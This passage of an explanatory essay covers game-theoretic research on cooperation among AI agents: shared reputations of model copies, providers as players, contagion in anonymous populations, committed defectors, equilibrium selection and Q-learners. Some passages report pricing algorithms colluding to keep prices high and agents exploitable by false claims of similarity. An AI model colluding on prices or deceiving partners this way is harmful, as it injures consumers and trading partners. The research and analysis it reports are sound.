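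The models were also poor at judging whether a score meant anything. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated to some extent even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. When Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised it as noise. Even those two sometimes cooperated when a random score was 100 per cent. A dishonest agent could therefore win cooperation by claiming to be similar to its partner.

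Genuine similarity scores gave mixed results. Kundu and colleagues compared the models' answers to existing sets of questions, told each pair how similar they were, and let them play a game in which mutual defection yields 1 and mutual cooperation yields 2. The average payoff was 1.73 when the score reflected agreement on moral dilemmas, but only 1.02 when it reflected agreement on a very hard exam of expert knowledge. The models disagreed so often on the exam that their low similarity scores led them to defect, although disagreement about specialist facts is weak evidence of how an agent will treat a trading partner.

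### One reputation for all copies

Because copies share weights, partners can also learn about all of them from how one behaves. This can strengthen punishment, because every copy may lose business if one misbehaves.

Suppose firm A runs ten copies, each with its own customer, and δ is 0.8. Keeping a customer's cooperation is worth 1 in each later round, or 4 in total after discounting. One copy then receives a large order. If customers judge each copy separately, cheating on that order pays whenever it gains the firm more than 4. If they judge all ten copies together, cheating loses the firm every customer's cooperation, which is worth 40. Since it would lose the other nine customers anyway, the firm would do best to cheat them in the same round, gaining 9. Cheating therefore pays only if the large order gains the firm more than 31.

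Now suppose the ten copies belong to ten different firms. If one firm cheats and all customers stop trusting the model, that firm still loses only its own 4, so the shared reputation adds no deterrence. The other nine firms lose 36 between them for something they didn't do.

It can still deter if the provider bears part of the loss and can prevent the offence. A provider that earns 10 per cent of what cooperation adds loses 4 when customers abandon the model, so it has a reason to retrain the model or cut off firms that misuse it. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993) describes a similar arrangement in car manufacturing. Buyers don't know who built their car, so they judge the manufacturer. The manufacturer can dismiss workers who do poor work, but only if somebody inside the firm can observe their conduct. Likewise, a provider can't protect the model's reputation if it can't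 see what its customers' agents do.

Tirole's main model explains how a group can get stuck with a bad reputation. Buyers have some chance of discovering that an agent has cheated before, and otherwise judge it by how the group behaves. Suppose that chance is 50 per cent, and that 20 per cent of agents are always honest, 10 per cent always cheat, and 70 per cent are opportunists who cheat when it benefits them. Each round, a tenth of the agents leave and similar newcomers replace them. Buyers give important work only to agents that are at least 75 per cent likely to be honest.

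If opportunists behave honestly, an agent with no known offence is honest with probability 0.94, so buyers trust it and it has a reputation worth protecting. If opportunists cheat, that probability is only 0.31, so buyers don't trust anyone and opportunists gain nothing by being honest. Both situations are equilibria if, for example, important work is worth 1 more to an agent than ordinary work, cheating gains it 0.3, and its δ is 0.855.

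If every opportunist cheats in one round for some temporary reason, they all keep cheating afterwards, because in this version of the model further offences don't make exposure more likely. Even if all later arrivals behaved honestly, an agent with no known offence would stay below the 75 per cent threshold for eight rounds. With these payoffs, new opportunists do better to cheat from the start than to wait that long. Their cheating prolongs the suspicion for the next arrivals, so the group never recovers. A crackdown that prevents cheating for one round doesn't help either, because buyers are still suspicious when it ends.

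New copies of a model could inherit a bad reputation in the same way. But Tirole's result depends on buyers not knowing how long an agent has been around. If partners can see which version of a model an agent runs, they can judge a new version separately from earlier ones. The provider could then escape a bad record by renaming its model, unless partners test the new version first. One copy's offence is also weaker evidence about other copies when it came from a principal's instructions or an attack, because the other copies may face neither.

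### Providers as the players

If copies can deviate together, the provider may be the player whose incentives matter. Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Who Is Really Playing?*. In their model, a few providers advise large populations of clients, who meet at random in many simultaneous games. Each client follows its provider's instructions without knowing which provider advises its opponent. Each provider tries to maximise the total payoff of its own clients.

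If every provider advises only one side of the market, such as buyers or sellers, a single round has the same equilibrium outcomes as the ordinary game. The outcomes can change when a provider advises both sides. In one example, one provider advises 90 per cent of the clients in a prisoner's dilemma and another advises the remaining 10 per cent. Each client gets −2 if both players cooperate and −4 if both defect, while a lone cooperator gets −5 and a lone defector gets 0.

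In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, so they average 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3. If it told them to defect as well, they would average −4. The small provider's clients mostly exploit the large provider's clients, so they average 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4.

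In some games, a large market share makes cooperation worthwhile but also makes the provider's clients easy to exploit. Shaki and colleagues show that the larger provider's clients do better in a game that rewards matching the majority's action, and that a medium-sized provider can do best in another game.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the large provider's clients have a clear reason to switch to the small provider, but they can't because the model fixes the market shares. At shares of 60 and 40 per cent, they would still have a reason to switch, since their average payoff would be −3.2, compared with −1.6 for the small provider's clients.

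Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem for providers in the repeated game. For any feasible set of payoffs that gives every provider strictly more than its minmax payoff, sufficiently patient providers have strategies that bring their payoffs as close to these as desired, and no provider can gain more than an arbitrarily small amount by deviating. In the 90 and 10 per cent example, the theorem covers universal cooperation, which pays every client −2. Even if the other provider does its worst, the large provider can secure an average of −2.3 for its clients and the small one −4, so both do better under universal cooperation.

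The large provider can hold the small provider to −4 by threatening to tell all its clients to defect. Carrying out the threat hurts the large provider too, because its own clients then also get −4. The theorem establishes an approximate Nash equilibrium, not a subgame perfect one, so it doesn't show that a provider would carry out such a threat.

With three or more providers, it is also hard to know which one to punish. Providers see how clients acted, but not who advised them. Suppose three providers advise 50, 30 and 20 per cent of clients, and all have agreed to recommend cooperation. If 10 per cent of clients then defect, any of the three could be responsible.

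In the proof, the providers solve this by taking turns under review. While the provider with 30 per cent of clients is under review, it tells all its clients to take the same action in a few rounds that it picks secretly at random. If that action is to defect, the others should see at most 30 per cent of clients defecting. If they see 40 per cent, another provider must be cheating, so they clear this one and review the next. A cheat can't avoid these tests because it doesn't know when they will happen. If the provider under review is the cheat, departures from the plan occur in too many rounds, and the others punish it for a fixed period. It can still cheat a little without exceeding the permitted number of rounds, but the providers can set the limits so that it gains very little.

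This construction turns a joint deviation by thousands of copies into a deviation by one player, which a folk theorem can handle. But it requires providers to know each other's market shares, or at least how likely different shares are. Providers must also be willing to occasionally give their clients bad instructions as a test.

The assumption that clients obey is plausible for simple software agents, and Shaki and colleagues cite evidence that people often follow AI advice even when it is wrong. But the assumption fails if a principal can tell its agent to ignore the provider's plan and defect, because the provider then no longer controls all the actions that the others would punish it for. The assumption that providers maximise their clients' total payoff is further from current practice. Shaki and colleagues say that developers typically optimise today's AI models to give each user a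 useful response, and they present their own model as a possible future. A provider that ignores how its clients' agents affect each other has no reason to recommend cooperation, however many copies it runs.

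## Large populations of anonymous agents

Without a provider to coordinate them, agents on an open network may deal with a stranger in every round. Suppose 1,000 data-trading agents form random pairs each week and play the running example once. Each agent sees what its partner did, but never learns who the partner was or what happened in other pairs. A victim therefore can't retaliate against the agent that cheated it or warn others. In theory, patient agents can still sustain cooperation by punishing the whole population for one agent's defection. This fails if a few agents always defect.

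### Contagion

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) and *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) analysed a version of grim trigger for strangers. An agent cooperates until any partner defects, and from then on defects against everybody. After one defection, both the defector and its victim defect in the next round, so there are soon four defectors, then eight. Game theorists call this contagion. Almost everyone defects after about 13 rounds in a population of 1,000, and after about 23 rounds in a population of a million.

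The first defector eventually suffers from the collapse it caused. It gets 3 from every partner that the contagion hasn't reached and 1 from every other partner, compared with 2 per round if it had cooperated. Camera and Gioffré (2013), in *A tractable analysis of contagious equilibria*, derive exact formulas for such payoffs. A simpler approximation, which follows the average spread of the contagion, gives the thresholds in the middle column:

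| Number of agents | Lowest δ with contagion | Lowest δ with a separate grim trigger for each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.965 | 0.999999 |

The last column is for agents that recognise one another and punish only the partner that cheated them. In a population of N, two given agents meet with probability 1/(N − 1) per round, so losing one partner's cooperation reduces a cheater's expected payoff by δ/[(1 − δ)(N − 1)]. This loss is at least 1 only if δ ≥ 1 − 1/N. With a million agents, contagion works if an agent expects to play about 29 rounds, whereas separate grim triggers work only if it expects to play a million.

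The threat of contagion isn't always credible. An agent that has met its first defector may prefer to keep cooperating for a while, because defecting would speed up the collapse. Ellison's solution is to weaken the punishment, for instance by using a public random draw to occasionally return everyone to cooperation. Northwestern University's *Lecture 16* (2023) explains that the punishment must be severe enough to stop agents from starting a contagion but mild enough that agents who meet a defector are willing to spread it. Both conditions can hold because defecting becomes more attractive as more of the other agents defect. If agents are indifferent between cooperating and starting a contagion, an agent that has already met a defector strictly prefers to defect.

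Ellison's version also survives independent mistakes, because cooperation restarts. But the mistakes must be rare relative to the size of the population, because each one starts a new contagion.

Contagion doesn't extend easily to other games. A buyer that receives one bad product still wants to buy from its next seller, who is probably honest, so it won't join a boycott. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games With Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) still proves a general folk theorem that needs no records or communication, only the usual dimension condition. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022), a survey of the field, illustrates how a plan can treat anonymous players differently. Suppose the plan lets one particular agent defect for many rounds while all the others cooperate. If a second agent also defects, the others meet defections about twice as often,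 and over enough rounds they can tell that there are two defectors. This works only if they know how many defectors to expect.

### When some agents always defect

Ellison warned that contagion would fail if even one player were "crazy" and always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that in a large population no other strategy would do much better. In their model, each player is either rational or a commitment type, who always takes the same action whatever the incentives, in this case defecting. Nobody knows exactly how many commitment types there are, and the distribution of their number is smooth, which means roughly that any number n is about as likely as n + 1. If each of 10,000 agents independently has a 1 per cent chance of being a committed defector, the expected number of defectors is 100, but the actual number typically differs from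 that by about 10.

The proof compares a rational agent's equilibrium plan with defecting in every round. Suppose there are 100 committed defectors and a rational agent copies them. The population then behaves exactly as it would if the agent had followed its plan and there had been 101 committed defectors. Since 100 and 101 are about equally likely, the other agents can't base a strong punishment on the difference.

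Sugaya and Wolitzky measure how detectable this switch is by Δ, the most it can change the probability of any event that depends on the number of permanent defectors, such as "there are more than 100". Payoffs in the running example range from 0 to 3, so the other agents' response can lower the copycat's average payoff by at most 3Δ per round. Whenever a rational agent cooperates, a committed defector's payoff is at least 1 higher. If rational agents cooperated in more than a fraction 3Δ of rounds, they would do better to copy the defectors. Adding another Δ allows for the chance that there are no committed defectors to compare with, so in a large population a rational agent cooperates in at most a fraction 4Δ of rounds, with later rounds discounted.

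When defectors are a small part of a large population and agents' types are independent, Δ depends on the expected number of defectors, n. It is about 1/e, or 0.37, when n is 1, and roughly 1/√(2πn) when n is larger.

| Expected number of committed defectors | Δ | Highest possible share of rounds in which a rational agent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | No limit from this theorem |
| 10 | 0.13 | 50 per cent |
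| 100 | 0.04 | 16 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 5 per cent |

With 100 expected defectors, the average payoff can't exceed about 1.16, even if 99 per cent of the agents are rational and would prefer to cooperate.

Neither greater patience nor better monitoring raises these limits. In the folk theorem, an agent weighs one round's gain against losses in later rounds, so a higher δ favours cooperation. This proof instead considers an agent that defects in every round, so its gains last as long as its losses and discounting affects both equally. Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem holds even if everyone sees every action, because agents that can't recognise a partner before they act can't treat a known defector differently from anyone else.

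The result depends on uncertainty about the number of defectors. If everyone knows that there are exactly 100, a 101st would be unmistakable, so Δ is 1 and the theorem places no limit on cooperation. Sugaya and Wolitzky give a similar, admittedly artificial example in which everyone knows that the number is even. The theorem is also uninformative if the expected number of defectors stays near one as the population grows.

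The same reasoning makes harmful cooperation harder. Sugaya and Wolitzky apply it to firms that try to raise prices by restricting output, when some firms, unaware that the others are colluding, produce the competitive amount. If the number of unaware firms is uncertain in the same way, industry profits fall towards zero as the number of firms grows. Sellers' pricing agents would therefore find it hard to collude in a large anonymous market.

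### Rewards cannot replace punishment

The 2020 theorem does not directly apply to agents that can recognise each other, because they can reward or punish particular agents. *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023) shows that cooperation can still fail among such agents if committed defectors always earn more than the population average.

Suppose 1,000 agents maintain a shared list of malicious websites. Contributing costs an agent 1 and gives the other 999 benefits worth 3 in total, split equally. If 990 agents contribute, each contributor gets about 1.97 after its costs, and each of the ten free-riders gets about 2.97. Now suppose agents can send contributors money as a reward. The free-riders send nothing, so the rational agents only pass money among themselves, and on average they still get no more than 1.97. A rational agent does better to stop contributing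 and paying, because free-riders still get about 1 more and an extra one would hardly be noticed. Voluntary contributions therefore collapse in a large population, even though everyone can see who deserves a reward.

An involuntary fine of more than 1 would reverse this, because free-riders would then earn less than contributors. In general, Sugaya and Wolitzky require that the other agents be able to hold a defector's payoff below the population average. In the running example, agents that recognise their partners can do this by defecting against known defectors and cooperating with everyone else. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem under perfect monitoring that covers this case.

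This remedy stops working if cooperation benefits bystanders too much. Suppose cooperating in the running example also gives every agent outside the pair an amount X. If X is above 0.5, a defector gains so much from other agents' cooperation that its payoff stays above the average even when they shun it. Sharing security warnings may benefit bystanders this much, but sending one customer accurate data probably doesn't.

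Rewards can work if they come from somebody outside the group. In another of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, a principal with enough money, whom everyone knows to be rational, pays each agent that works, so rational agents always work. A platform could play this role for the shared list. If many principals share the role and each may be a type that never pays, the payments stop and the agents stop working.

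### How well open agent networks fit the theorem

Faulty, hijacked and badly instructed agents can all act as committed defectors. A bug may make an agent skip its data checks in every exchange, an attacker may control it, or its principal may have told it to minimise costs without mentioning quality. None of these agents responds to the threat of losing future cooperation.

The theorem's limit on cooperation depends on the expected number of such agents, not on their share of the population. If developers cut the share from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent while the network grows from 10,000 to a million agents, the expected number is still 100 and the limit is still 16 per cent. To keep the expected number near one, the share would have to fall as fast as the network grew.

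The number of defectors may not be smoothly distributed when agents share models. Suppose five models each drive 2,000 agents, and a fault in a model affects all of its agents. The number of defectors is then 0, 2,000, 4,000 and so on, so a 2,001st would stand out. If hijackings and bad instructions also affect about 100 agents independently, the total varies in small steps again, and Δ is no higher than about 0.04, whatever happens to the models. More generally, Sugaya and Wolitzky note that types may share a common cause, as long as they vary independently once that cause is fixed.

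If agents can see which model each of them runs on, correlated faults can help expose a deliberate defector. An agent that defects while every other copy of its model cooperates can't credibly blame a fault in the model, though it could still claim that somebody had hijacked it. The 2023 theorem excludes such cases by assuming that all pairs of players' types are equally linked.

The assumption that defectors never stop is less realistic. An operator may notice a hijacking and repair the agent within a few rounds. Short, independent faults resemble the mistakes that Ellison's strategy can survive if they are rare enough. The theorem does allow other commitment types, such as agents that defect at random, as long as the number of permanent defectors is uncertain. An agent that an attacker controls for its whole time on the network counts as a permanent defector, even if that time is short.

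Matching on real networks is also less random than in the model. Sugaya and Wolitzky allow some pairs to meet more often than others, but with the running example's payoffs, their argument works only if the most likely pair is less than about 1.4 times as likely to meet as the least likely pair. The ratio is far higher when agents return to the same few suppliers. The theorem fits best where a platform assigns each task to whichever agent is free and hides the agents' identities.

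Finally, the theorem applies to agents that maximize their own payoff. A developer could train its agents to cooperate with strangers regardless of payoff, and only experiments can show how far current models do this. But such an agent earns 1 less in every round than it would by defecting, whatever its partner does, so its principal has a reason to replace it.

### How large a group can be

Recognising partners isn't enough to sustain cooperation if the population is too large. Wolitzky describes another theorem, proved with Sugaya, about agents that know whom they are meeting but see only what their own partners do. If each agent has a small independent probability of being a committed defector, and the population is large relative to the number of rounds an agent expects to play, cooperation again almost disappears. Each round, an agent learns only whether its current partner cooperated.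 It would need on the order of 10,000 rounds to keep track of 10,000 agents, and an agent that expects to play 500 has little reason to fear a punishment that would take so long to arrive.

A platform could supply more information by checking agents itself. Suppose it checks 100 of the 10,000 agents at random in each round, and everyone defects from then on against any agent it catches. An agent that defects gains 1 but has a 1 per cent chance of being caught and then losing 1 in every later round, so deterrence requires a δ of at least about 0.99. If the network grew to a million agents and the platform still checked only 100, δ would have to be at least 0.9999. Wolitzky reports that, in general, the incentives a monitoring system can provide depend on agents' patience and on how much information the system produces *per agent*.

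Publishing only the total number of defections works much worse. Suppose 10,000 agents each defect by mistake in 1 per cent of rounds, and everyone punishes everyone else when the total in a round exceeds a limit. If the limit is near the average of 100, mistakes alone trigger the punishment about half the time. If the limit is far above 100, mistakes rarely trigger the punishment, but a single deliberate defection rarely does either. For collective punishment like this to work, the number of rounds that agents expect to play must grow almost exponentially with the size of the group.

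Agents can also pool what they know. Wolitzky reports that a folk theorem holds again, under much weaker conditions on patience, if partners can tell each other before they act how every other agent has behaved. People can gossip about only a few acquaintances, but a list of one-bit verdicts on 10,000 agents takes only 1,250 bytes. However, the agents need names that the list can refer to and a reason to report honestly. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* proves a related folk theorem for communities in which each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, membership or licence.

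Smaller groups reduce the amount of information that agents need. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, note that members of a small group can observe one another accurately and threaten to exclude a cheat. Suppose each agent plays a separate grim trigger with each partner it recognises, and a share z of agents always defect. Cooperating at a first meeting is worthwhile if

(1 − z) × δ/[(1 − δ)(N − 1)] ≥ 1.

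At δ = 0.99, this allows groups of up to 100 agents if none are committed defectors, 99 if 1 per cent are, and 90 if 10 per cent are. Committed defectors do little damage here because each loses its partners one by one while the other agents keep cooperating. At δ = 0.95, the limit is about 19 agents if 1 per cent are committed defectors.

Agents that deal only within a small community lose access to better partners outside it. An agent that needs a rare legal database, for example, may find no supplier among the 99 other members. Wolitzky describes a model by Jackson and Xing in which an outside market does every task more efficiently than the community does. Partners in the market are anonymous, so an agent that cheats there pays only a limited fine, whereas one that cheats in the community loses all its dealings with the other members. The best arrangement usually keeps some tasks inside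 the community, partly because this makes the market safer too. Suppose cheating in the market gains an agent 1, the fine is 0.5, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the community finds out and expels the agent. The agent is then honest in the market if its place in the community is worth at least 2.5. Moving every task to the market would remove that incentive.

Small groups also need some control over who joins, or cheats could move between groups just as whitewashers change names. Even a pair that stays together until one side leaves has this problem. Wolitzky shows that pairs can solve it by withholding cooperation at the start, which serves the same purpose as dues from newcomers. In the running example, two rounds of mutual defection with each new partner are enough if the relationship has at least about a 0.62 chance of surviving each round. If that chance is 0.95, agents average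 a payoff of 1.90 per round, compared with 2 if everyone cooperated from the start.

Committed defectors can even help sustain cooperation in this setting. Wolitzky cites work by Ghosh and Ray in which a moderate share of defectors among the unattached agents makes it risky to abandon a good partner, so new pairs can cooperate from the first round. If there are too few defectors, a cheat can easily find another victim, and if there are too many, trusting a new partner isn't worth the risk.

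## Choosing among equilibria when agents are trained separately

Even if two firms' agents are patient, recognise each other, see every action and know of no last round, they can still end up defecting forever. The folk theorem shows only that cooperation is one equilibrium among many. The question of which equilibrium players reach is called equilibrium selection.

Developers who train their agents separately may end up with different equilibria. Suppose firm A's agent practised only against copies of itself and learned grim trigger, while firm B's agent practised against its own copies and learned to always defect. Each strategy is a best reply to itself, so neither agent could have done better in training by changing only its own strategy. When the two meet, firm A's agent gets 0 in the first round, and both get 1 from then on.

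Two agents that have both learned to cooperate can also fail to cooperate with each other. Suppose firm A's agent answers a defection with two rounds of mutual defection and then returns to cooperation, while firm B's agent plays grim trigger. They cooperate until one of them defects by mistake. After that, firm A's agent repeatedly defects twice and then cooperates once, while firm B's agent always defects. Firm A's agent averages 0.67 per round, less than the 1 it could secure by always defecting, and firm B's agent averages 1.67. Either strategy would have worked with a copy of itself if δ were high enough.

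### Risk dominance

Which plan should an agent adopt if it doesn't know its partner's? Suppose the only candidates are grim trigger and permanent defection. In the running example, the agent's average payoffs per round are:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Play grim trigger** | 2 | δ |
| **Always defect** | 3 − 2δ | 1 |

Grim trigger gets δ against a defector because it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later one. If the partner plays grim trigger with probability p, grim trigger is at least as good as permanent defection when

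2p + δ(1 − p) ≥ (3 − 2δ)p + (1 − p),

which simplifies to δ(1 + p) ≥ 1. An agent that is certain of its partner (p = 1) needs a δ of only 1/2, the threshold at which cooperation becomes possible. An agent that thinks both plans equally likely (p = 1/2) needs a δ of 2/3. In a choice between two strategies, the risk-dominant one is the better reply to a partner that is equally likely to play either. Cooperation is therefore possible but not risk-dominant when δ is between 1/2 and 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, grim trigger averages 1.3 against such a partner and permanent defection averages 1.4.

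By the same condition, an agent should cooperate only if its confidence that the other agent will reciprocate is at least (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is two-thirds at δ = 0.6, a quarter at δ = 0.8 and a ninth at δ = 0.9. Long relationships therefore make the cooperative equilibrium easier to select, as well as making cooperation possible, because the gains from continued cooperation can be many times larger than the loss from misplacing trust once.

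For other payoffs, let g be the gain from defecting against a cooperator and ℓ the loss from cooperating against a defector, each divided by the difference between the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Cooperation is possible when δ is at least g/(1 + g) and risk-dominant when δ is at least (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ). The first formula leaves out ℓ because players in a cooperative equilibrium never expect to cooperate alone. In the running example, g and ℓ are both 1. If a lone cooperator got −7 instead of 0, ℓ would be 8. The first threshold would still be 1/2, but the second would rise from 2/3 to 9/10.

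Experiments with people favour the second threshold. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) used a set of axioms to derive a critical discount factor higher than the standard one. When they changed the game so that the two thresholds gave different predictions, people cooperated as the new threshold predicted.

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled 157,170 choices by 2,415 people from 15 papers. By the seventh repeated game that people played, the shares who cooperated in the first round were:

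| | Condition fails | Condition holds |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperation is possible in equilibrium** | 14 per cent | 49 per cent |
| **Cooperation is risk-dominant** | 16 per cent | 56 per cent |

These averages look similar because many games fall on the same side of both thresholds. The games between the thresholds are more informative, and in those Dal Bó and Fréchette found about as little cooperation as in games that people play only once. In one such game, with δ = 0.75, g = 1 and ℓ = 8, few people cooperated even though δ was well above the first threshold.

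Even when cooperation is risk-dominant, people may not cooperate at high rates. At δ = 0.875, 86 per cent of people cooperated when g and ℓ were both a third, but at most 35 per cent did in two higher-stakes games where cooperation was also risk-dominant. People cooperated at high rates only when they needed very little confidence in their partner for cooperating to be worthwhile.

Chance experiences also shaped what people learned. Someone whose previous partner had opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to open with it in the next game, which was usually with a different partner. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that if people's initial beliefs are close to the dividing line, such experiences could lead to very different behaviour in the long run. Two training runs that start from the same model could diverge in a similar way.

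### Why independent learners tend to defect

The simplest way to train an agent for a repeated game is to let it learn from its own payoffs while treating the other agent as part of the environment. Suppose both agents start by choosing at random. Each cooperates half the time regardless of what the other did in the last round, so defecting earns 1 more in the current round and doesn't reduce later payoffs. Both agents therefore learn to defect. Reciprocating would have earned more against a partner that also reciprocated, but neither agent has encountered one. Once both defect, an agent that tries cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 1, so it goes back to defecting.

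Researchers often study this process with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates how much each action is worth in each situation and keeps these estimates, called Q-values, in a table. After each round, the algorithm moves the estimate for the action it took towards the payoff it got plus the discounted value of its best next action. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes explores by picking one at random.

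In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Meylahn and Schäfer (2026) study pairs of Q-learners that remember only the previous round and never stop exploring. A prisoner's dilemma between such learners has at most three equilibria in which both use the same strategy: permanent defection, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift. Agents using win-stay, lose-shift cooperate after a round in which they chose the same action and defect after one in which they chose different actions. A single defection therefore leads to one round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes.

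Grim trigger sustains little cooperation when learners explore. If each learner picks at random in one round out of ten, it departs from its plan in one round out of twenty. When both are cooperating, one of them defects by accident about every ten rounds. They return to cooperation only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes 400 rounds on average, so both would cooperate in only about 2.5 per cent of rounds. In the simulations, learners hardly ever settled on grim trigger.

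Win-stay, lose-shift survives exploration, but it punishes defection for only one round, which is never enough to deter it in the running example. Learners with a one-round memory therefore have no way to cooperate that is both robust to exploration and an equilibrium, even if δ is 0.99.

Meylahn and Schäfer estimate when learners will spend most of their time cooperating by comparing how easily random fluctuations dislodge each equilibrium. They look for the situation where the best action is only slightly better than the alternative, because a few unlucky rounds there can reverse the learner's choice. When exploration is rare, their condition reduces to δ > g + ℓ. In the running example g + ℓ is 2, so no discount factor satisfies it. If mutual cooperation paid 2.8 instead of 2, the discount factor would have to exceed 0.67 with almost no exploration, and about 0.85 if the learners explored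 in one round out of ten. Risk dominance would require only 0.4.

The condition is a heuristic, not a theorem. Meylahn and Schäfer checked it on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with runs of 200 million rounds. Its predictions scored between 0.85 and 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always predicting the same outcome scores at most 0.5. They did not test discount factors above 0.85, because learning at those values was too erratic to settle within a run.

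Other studies of Q-learners also find that the risk of cooperating alone matters. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learners with people in the same repeated dilemmas and found that the algorithms tended to cooperate less than people did, particularly when cooperation was risky or was not an equilibrium. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) identifies the payoff to a lone cooperator as the main source of the risk. It also reports that patterns from simulated learners help predict when people cooperate.

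These learners are much simpler than language models, which start with knowledge of the prisoner's dilemma and reciprocity. But fine-tuning a language model on payoffs from games against a changing partner creates the same incentive to defect.

### When learning algorithms do collude

Some independent learners do reach cooperative outcomes, and the best-known cases are harmful. Meylahn and Schäfer describe simulations by Calvano and colleagues and by Klein in which Q-learning algorithms set prices for competing firms. Although nobody had instructed them to collude, the algorithms kept prices above the competitive level and followed patterns of reward and punishment consistent with collusion.

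It is less clear whether the punishments sustained the high prices. In most of these studies, exploration fades to almost nothing during training. Abada and Lambin, as summarised by Meylahn and Schäfer, argue that this fading causes the cooperation and that the apparent punishments may be by-products of learning. Once the algorithms stop exploring, they no longer test whether a different price would earn more, so they can stay at high prices that they would abandon if they kept learning. Algorithms in real markets may have to keep exploring because demand changes.

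Cooperation can arise even when agents have no memory of past play and so cannot threaten to punish defection. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022), two Q-learners played a game in which each has two dollars and may invest them in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor between 1 and 2, and the players split it. When the factor was high, the learners cycled between cooperation and defection, and cooperated much of the time. After both switched to defection, their estimates of the value of defecting fell almost at once. Their estimates for cooperating were still high because neither had tried it recently, so both went back to cooperating.

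In relative terms, the running example's payoffs match a growth factor of 1.33, but this kind of cooperation usually needs a much higher one. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) found that when each new payoff had a weight of 0.5 per cent in the learners' estimates, cooperation emerged only at growth factors of about 1.8 or more. At 1.8, defecting against a cooperator gains a player just 20 cents, while mutual cooperation gives each player $1.60 more than mutual defection. Lowering the discount factor also reduced cooperation at growth factors up to 1.6.

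*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) studies a learner that plays against itself with a growth factor of 1.8 and a one-round memory. Here too, less exploration made the learner more likely to reach win-stay, lose-shift, as did smaller learning steps. It never reached that strategy when it explored in 20 per cent of rounds.

Selection succeeded in these cases under favourable conditions. The rewards for cooperating were high relative to the temptation to defect, exploration was rare or faded away, and the algorithms learned together, with thousands or millions of rounds to adapt to each other. Rival firms' pricing programs can learn together even if different developers wrote them, as long as they keep learning in the same market, but two data-trading agents cannot if their developers stopped training them before they met.

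### Agents that disagree about what is fair

One remedy for the drift to defection is opponent shaping, which trains an agent to anticipate how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. If firm A's agent reciprocates, the other agent will learn that cooperation brings it higher rewards and will cooperate more, which benefits firm A's agent. An independent learner misses this benefit because it treats the other agent's behaviour as fixed.

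In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues tested LOLA, an opponent-shaping algorithm introduced by Foerster and colleagues in 2018, by training pairs of agents with it and then matching agents from different pairs. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the newly matched agents always cooperated.

But a prisoner's dilemma has one obvious way to cooperate. Suppose instead that two firms' agents must choose a format for a joint database every week. If both choose firm A's format, firm A gets 4 and firm B gets 2. If both choose firm B's, firm A gets 2 and firm B gets 4. If their choices differ, each firm gets 1. Agreeing on either format is an equilibrium of the stage game, and repetition adds many more equilibria.

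Now suppose each developer trains its agent with copies that all follow the developer's own convention, and teaches it to treat any other choice as a defection. Firm A's agent chooses firm A's format, firm B's agent chooses firm B's, and each responds to the other's choice by sticking with its own. Both firms get 1 in every round, although either would get 2 by giving way. This happens even though both agents have enough patience and information, and neither is trying to exploit the other.

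Because the game is symmetric, a natural compromise is to pick the format each week with a coin flip that both agents can see, which gives each an average of 3. Stastny and colleagues point out that every impartial standard of fairness favors this compromise. Research on zero-shot coordination, which aims to train agents to cooperate with partners they have never met, similarly rules out conventions that rest on arbitrary labels. Swapping the firms' names leaves the format game unchanged, so a rule such as "always use firm A's format" would not be allowed. But the agents still need a way to carry out the compromise, and Stastny and colleagues note that unmodified LOLA would fail even in a symmetric game like this.

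Choosing an equilibrium is harder in asymmetric games. Suppose the first format pays one firm 4 and the other 1, the second pays each firm 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. A developer that wants to maximise the total payoff prefers the first format, which yields 5 instead of 4. One that wants to help the worse-off firm prefers the second. One that wants to maximise the product of the two payoffs prefers to toss a coin between the formats, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, while either format alone gives 4. Each developer can defend its choice as impartial, yet their agents may never agree on a format.

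Stastny and colleagues found this problem in two asymmetric games, the game with these payoffs and one in which two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. In the second game, the coins that the agents had to collect together benefited one of them more. Agents trained together did well. Agents trained separately did slightly worse when they followed the same standard of fairness and much worse when they followed different ones. With LOLA, nobody had chosen a standard, and different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes.

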